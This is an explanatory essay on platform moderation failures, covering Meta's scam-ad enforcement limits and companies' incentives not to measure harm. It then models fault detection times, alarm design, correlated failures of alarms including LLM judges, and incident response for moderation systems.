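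If high-risk ads brought in $3.5 billion in that half-year too, the team could have blocked only about 4% of them by value before reaching the limit. Meta said 0.15% was not a hard limit.

Meta also called the 10% estimate rough and overly broad, according to The Insider's *Еврокомиссия обвинила Meta в нарушении законодательства ЕС из-за дипфейков и мошеннической рекламы*, but didn't give another figure. It told Platformer that the documents gave "a selective view" because they focused on its efforts to measure the problem and left out much of what it had done about it. Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam content that year. It could have done so and still limited how much money it was willing to lose by removing more.

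Meta identified scam ads as a risk in each of its first four annual risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, and the risk stayed largely the same throughout, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Requiring a company to describe a risk every year evidently doesn't ensure that the company reduces it. The public reports also didn't convey the size of the problem or the limit on enforcement.

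In its preliminary finding, the Commission said that millions of scam ads had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had not done enough against fake accounts set up to post them in bulk, according to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). Infokava reported that the Commission relied partly on Meta's answers to its questions and on complaints from Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Commission is still examining whether Meta's business model makes fraud harder to tackle.

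Meta rejects the finding. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, with a proactive rate of 92%. That rate excludes ads that nobody caught.

### Why a company might prefer not to look

Companies have good reasons to look for faults. Users and honest advertisers may leave a platform full of scams, and a fault is usually cheaper to fix early. The Commission can also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the amount depends partly on how long the breach lasted. Meta's revenue was more than $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine is over $12 billion, far more than the $1 billion in fines it reportedly expected.

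But a company that measures a harm also creates evidence that it knew. Suppose a fault exists, and consider only its cost to the company (all the figures are illustrative). If the company looks, it finds the fault and spends $50 million fixing it. There is a 20% chance that the internal report leaks, which costs another $200 million in fines and lawsuits. If the company doesn't look, it pays $300 million, but only if outsiders find the fault:

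- cost of looking: $50 million + 20% × $200 million = $90 million
- cost of not looking: $300 million × chance that outsiders find the fault

If outsiders have a 10% chance of finding a fault, a company that doesn't look for it loses $30 million on average, which is less than looking would cost. Looking becomes cheaper once that chance exceeds 30%. If the law protected companies that promptly disclosed and fixed what they found, so that a leak cost them nothing extra, looking would become cheaper above about 17%. Better outside checks can therefore lead companies to find faults that outsiders would have missed.

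Disclosure can also put an honest company at a disadvantage. No platform publicly reports how common scams are, as Platformer notes, so a company that published a figure might look worse than competitors that had never measured theirs. Requiring all platforms to publish the same measurement would remove this problem. Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the platform chooses and pays them and can replace a critical one.

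Leaks and court cases have supplied much of what the public knows about failures inside Meta, including the engineers' report on the ranking fault, the Instagram survey and the results of Project Mercury. These documents are especially valuable because staff wrote them for colleagues and had access to data that outsiders lack. But leakers and opposing lawyers choose documents that support their case, so the documents are not a random sample, and a preliminary estimate may look more certain in a headline than it did to the staff who made it. Reuters could report an estimate of Meta's revenue from scams only because Meta had made one, and a leak or court order cannot reveal a measurement that nobody made.

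## Estimating how long a given fault would go unnoticed

Outsiders can rarely tell how quickly a company would notice a particular fault, but the company's engineers, or an auditor with access to its records, can estimate this before the fault occurs. They need a separate estimate for each fault, because monitoring that finds one kind of fault within minutes may never find another.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) defines a gray failure as one where at least one user of a computer system observes a problem while the system's own checks find it healthy. In one example from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers' virtual machines had severe network problems, but the monitoring software reached those machines by another route that still worked, so repair began only after a customer complained. In a 2024 talk with the same title, Li and Huang still blamed such faults for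 most major Azure breakdowns. A moderation team that tests only its classifier could similarly miss problems that its users experience.

### The procedure

1. Name the fault precisely: what stops working, for whom, and whether it happens suddenly or gradually. "The classifier gets worse" is too vague to estimate anything from.
2. Estimate how much the fault would change each signal, such as prevalence, user reports or appeals.
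3. Compare each change with the smallest one that the signal can reliably detect.
4. Find out who reads the signal, how often, and whether they can fix the fault or call someone who can.
5. Estimate the time to detection and the harm done by then.

The fourth step is easy to skip. In *Know thy enemy*, a guide from Google's cloud business, Brown counts a fault as detected only when information about it has reached a person or system that can fix it. By that standard, the complaints on YouTube's help pages in October 2019 didn't count as detection until they reached someone who could change the comment filter.

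Brown ranks risks by the loss they are likely to cause in a year:

expected loss = (time to detect + time to repair) × failures per year × share of users affected

For a single moderation fault, a simpler version is enough:

harm = extra harm per day × (days to detection + days to repair)

Most of these inputs are guesses. Brown advises aiming for estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, which is often enough to distinguish a fault that would last a week from one that would last years.

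### Four faults on one platform

Suppose a platform shows 10 billion views a day with a prevalence of 0.1%, so 10 million views a day are violating. It measures prevalence daily and can reliably detect a change of 6% from one week to the next. (All the figures for this platform are illustrative.)

**Demotion fails everywhere.** Views of violating posts rise by 30%, far above the 6% limit, so the weekly average should set off the alarm on the second day. The alarm may not go off if most of the posts that should have been demoted break no rule, as with much of the misinformation in the Facebook ranking fault. In either case, software that checks each post's ranking score would find the fault within minutes.

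**Recall collapses in one language.** The language accounts for 1% of views, and prevalence in it triples, so the global figure rises by only 2%, too little to trigger the alarm. A threefold rise is about the smallest that a separate estimate for the language could detect, with roughly an 80% chance of doing so in the first full week. If the alarm compares each week with the one before instead of with a fixed baseline, it can only catch the rise in that first week, because later comparisons are between two bad weeks.

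**The system wrongly removes one group's posts.** A classifier misreads a common word in one dialect, and the platform removes 2,000 innocent posts a day on top of its usual million removals. If 9% of removals were already wrong, the share rises to about 9.2%. To detect that rise, reviewers would have to check about 400,000 removals from before the fault and as many from after it. Appeals are more useful. If a fifth of the affected users appeal, that adds 400 appeals a day, which nobody would notice among 50,000. But anyone who sorted the appeals by the words in the removed posts would see the jump on the first day. Sorting by language might not help, because a platform doesn't normally record which dialect its users speak.

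**A ranking change slowly increases a harm that no rule covers.** Each week, people see 0.05% more posts that make them feel worse about their bodies. Prevalence doesn't change. Suppose 10% of users report the resulting bad feeling in surveys, this share grows in proportion to the posts, and the survey can detect a rise of one percentage point. The survey would then take almost four years to detect the change. A holdout would detect it sooner, provided somebody has decided to count these posts. As in the earlier example of a slow ranking change, it would take a year with 23,000 users in each group, about six months with 100,000, and about eight weeks with a million.

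The table gives the time until each method could detect the fault. "No" means that the method probably never would.

| Method | Demotion fails | Recall collapses in one language | One group's posts wrongly removed | Slow harm that no rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test posts sent through the whole system | Minutes | Minutes, if the set covers the language | Minutes, if the set includes the word | No |
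| Views of demoted posts | About a day | No | No | No |
| Global prevalence | Two days, if the posts break rules | No | No | No |
| Prevalence by language | Two days, if the posts break rules | One to two weeks | No | No |
| User reports | Days, if at all | Days, if staff sort them by language and type | No | No |
| Appeals | No | No | Days, if staff sort them by word | No |
| Regular surveys | No | No | No | About four years |
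| Long holdout | Only if holdout users have the old code | Only if holdout users have the old model | Only if holdout users have the old model | Two months to a year |

Several of these faults would be caught quickly only if somebody had already written a test in the right language or set up the right way to sort appeals. Otherwise, the language fault and the wrongful removals could last until outsiders complained enough, and the slow harm could last until somebody replaced the ranking for other reasons.

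### What a delay costs

The demotion fault adds 3 million violating views a day, for a total of 6 million if engineers catch and fix it in two days. The language fault adds only 200,000 a day, but if it lasts two years the total is 146 million, about 24 times the demotion fault's total.

The difference is much larger for each person affected. Someone who sees 200 posts a day would see an average of 0.12 extra violating posts during the two-day demotion fault, while a speaker of the affected language would see about 290 over two years.

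The comparison also assumes a quick repair. If the demotion fault lasted 49 days, it would do more total harm than two years of the language fault. The Facebook ranking fault did visible harm for at least 131 days, which at 3 million views a day would be 393 million views. Engineers seem to have noticed that fault early, so faster detection would hardly have reduced the total, but finding the cause faster could have reduced it a great deal.

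Expected harm also depends on how often each fault occurs. If demotion fails once every two years and takes 12 days to detect and fix, the expected harm is 18 million views a year. If the platform has 20 languages of this size and each suffers a two-year collapse once a decade, two collapses begin in an average year, with an expected harm of 292 million views. Counting views treats a scam and a video of a killing as equally bad, so a real assessment would need to weight views by severity. To compare violating views with wrongful removals, somebody also has to judge how many of one are as bad as one of the other.

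An alarm can track accumulated harm instead of the size of a change. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on monitoring online services, recommends giving each service an "error budget", the number of errors its owners will tolerate in a month. Software alerts an engineer immediately if a fault uses 2% of the budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and opens a less urgent ticket if it uses 10% in three days.

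Our platform could set a monthly budget of 30 million extra violating views. The demotion fault would use 10% of it in a day. The language fault would use 2% in three days and 20% in a month, so it would never set off an alarm. If the language had its own budget of 300,000 views a month, in proportion to its share of all views, the fault would use it up in a day and a half. However, moderation alerts can't be as fast as Google's hourly ones, because the platform has to label posts before it knows how much of the budget has been used.

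### Why alarms fail together

Multiplying the miss rates of several alarms gives the chance that they all miss a fault only if the alarms fail independently. If three alarms each missed 30% of faults and failed independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of faults would get past all three.

But suppose that a quarter of all faults involve a language or a kind of post that none of the three alarms can detect. If each alarm also misses about 7% of the other faults, it misses 30% overall. About 25% of faults then get past all three, nine times as many as the multiplication suggested. Nobody could tell this from the alarms' individual records, because each alarm misses 30% of faults in both cases.

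Alarms that rely on language models are especially likely to fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT, Claude and Grok models on choosing the better of two chatbot answers. On one dataset, each was right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because adjusting for it barely changed the correlation between leading models' errors on that dataset.

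Switching to another kind of automated judge may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", another type of system for grading work against set criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study covered only two decision models, so others might share fewer errors with language models.

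Weaker models may be more useful as a second check than their accuracy suggests. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models counted as 1.9 independent votes, and adding five smaller open models raised this to 3.8. The smaller models made many more mistakes, but different ones from the leading models. This helps find blind spots, although somebody has to investigate the extra false alarms.

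Alarms can also fail together for ordinary reasons. If prevalence, user reports and views of demoted posts all come from one database, an error in its language labels will affect all three. Alarms that all go to the same engineer will go unread when she is on holiday.

To estimate the chance that all the alarms miss the same fault, engineers can switch off demotion or block a language on an isolated copy of the system and record which alarms go off. Until they have done this, they can safely assume only that the alarms together detect as many faults as the best single alarm, which in the example is 70% rather than 97%.

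### From the alarm to the repair

Several guides describe what to do after an alarm. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, is about cyberattacks, but most of its steps also apply to moderation faults.

The team first checks that the problem is real. If prevalence rises, it can recheck the labels, as Pinterest does. NIST recommends deciding in advance what counts as an incident and giving the people who handle incidents the authority to act. Otherwise, an analyst may spend weeks persuading the ranking team that the problem matters.

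NIST also advises against handling incidents in the order they arrive, since resources are limited. When ranking faults, a team should consider how long each is likely to last as well as its daily harm. A team that considers only daily harm would rightly repair demotion before the language fault, but it might then keep finding more urgent repairs and leave the language fault for two years.

Next, the team limits the damage. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* advises engineers to first make the system work as well as it can, and to save the logs so they can look for the cause later. On our platform, the team might temporarily send borderline removals in the affected dialect to human reviewers, or use a cruder form of demotion that doesn't use the broken code.

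The search for the cause usually starts with recent changes. If there are too many to read, engineers can use bisection. They run the version from halfway through the list of changes, see whether the fault is present, and discard the half that can't contain the cause. With 4,000 changes, this takes about 12 tests:

log₂ 4,000 ≈ 12

Twelve tests may take an afternoon if a test post can show whether the fault is present, but they take nearly three months if each requires a week of labelling. Bisection also fails if the cause is older than the first change on the list. Facebook's engineers might have had this problem if they had searched only the changes from autumn 2021.

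Google also suggests bisecting the system itself, which works however old the fault is. Engineers send in a test post and check it halfway through, for example just after the classifier scores it. If the score is right, the fault lies further along.

Different teams usually own the classifiers and the code that acts on their results. Huang and colleagues describe Azure teams blaming each other for failures because none had clear evidence of the cause. It helped to combine reports from many machines and look for the equipment they shared. Similarly, if demotion fails for both nudity and misinformation, the fault is probably in code that both use, not in either classifier.

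Undoing the suspected change can fix the fault and also test the suspicion. If the numbers return to normal, the suspicion is stronger, but *Debug production safely*, a programming tutorial, notes that this is still only a correlation. It also advises checking whether the suspected cause explains both what broke and what didn't. According to Google, engineers can often identify only a probable cause for a fault in a live system, partly because several conditions may have to coincide to produce it.

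The team then measures how many people the fault affected. NIST calls this one of the hardest parts of a response and warns that a superficial search may leave the problem in place elsewhere. After finding the language fault, for instance, engineers should check every other language the same model handles.

Old samples can be used to estimate how common violations were during the fault. If the platform labels 1,000 random views a day in the language, after two years it has 730,000, including about 2,200 violating ones. One day's sample contains only about three violating views, but the combined samples give average prevalence to within about 4% of its true value, provided the labels are right. If the labelling model had the same blind spot, people would have to label the samples again. For wrongful removals, the team also needs to find the posts, restore them and cancel any penalties against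 their authors.

### When the numbers recover by themselves

An intermittent fault can disappear before anyone finds the cause, as the surge in Facebook's feed did several times. It also makes bisection unreliable, because if the fault is active only half the time, a faulty version will pass half of the tests and send the engineers to the wrong part of the list. Repeating each test five times would reduce that risk to about 3% if the results were independent, but if the fault is inactive for weeks, a faulty version would pass all five tests run on the same day.

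Some alarms miss intermittent faults. In Google's example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten, so an alarm that requires ten continuous minutes of errors never goes off. Similarly, if a moderation team ignores any alarm that doesn't last two days, it will miss a fault that is active on alternate days.

NIST recommends monitoring systems after a repair and declaring the incident over only when it meets set criteria. A team can base one criterion on how often the fault used to return. If it came back at random, on average once every three weeks, the chance of a quiet period of t weeks while the fault is still there is:

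e^(−t/3)

This falls to 5% after nine weeks, so the team should keep the incident open for at least that long, even if the chart looks normal after one week. Nine weeks of normal readings would be weaker evidence if the fault depended on something seasonal, such as an election.

### Which improvement helps with which fault

More labels help less than one might expect. To detect a 2% change in global prevalence instead of a 6% change, the platform would need nine times as many, and even then the language fault would be at the limit of what it could detect. If it currently labels 100,000 views a day, that means another 800,000. Labeling an extra 9,000 a day in the affected language would work better, because the platform could then detect a rise of about 50% in that language. Doing this for 20 languages would take 180,000 extra labels a day. For the demotion fault, more labels would speed up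 detection by a day at most, and for the slow harm they would not help unless somebody first defined what to label.

Separate alarms for each language or group are the most worthwhile safeguard against the language fault. Detecting it in two weeks instead of two years would prevent about 143 million views of violating content. Sorting appeals by word would cut the time to detect the wrongful removals from months to days. The main drawback is false alarms, which increase with the number of groups.

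End-to-end tests are most valuable for the demotion fault. Finding it within minutes instead of two days would save up to 6 million views. A failed test can also show where the fault is, and if that shortened the repair by 30 days, it would save another 90 million. The tests would also detect the language fault and the wrongful removals if they covered the right words. Google warns that if engineers count test traffic together with real traffic, successful tests can hide the errors that users experience.

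A longer holdout is the only one of these improvements that would reveal the slow harm. With 23,000 users in each group, a six-month holdout would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it, compared with about 80% after a year. Quadrupling the groups would give the same 80% at six months. The platform wouldn't have to measure the difference every day, because a few missed samples won't hide a trend that lasts for months or years, according to a passage on Google's monitoring published by O'Reilly. But the platform would miss the harm if it ended the holdout early or never chose to count those posts.
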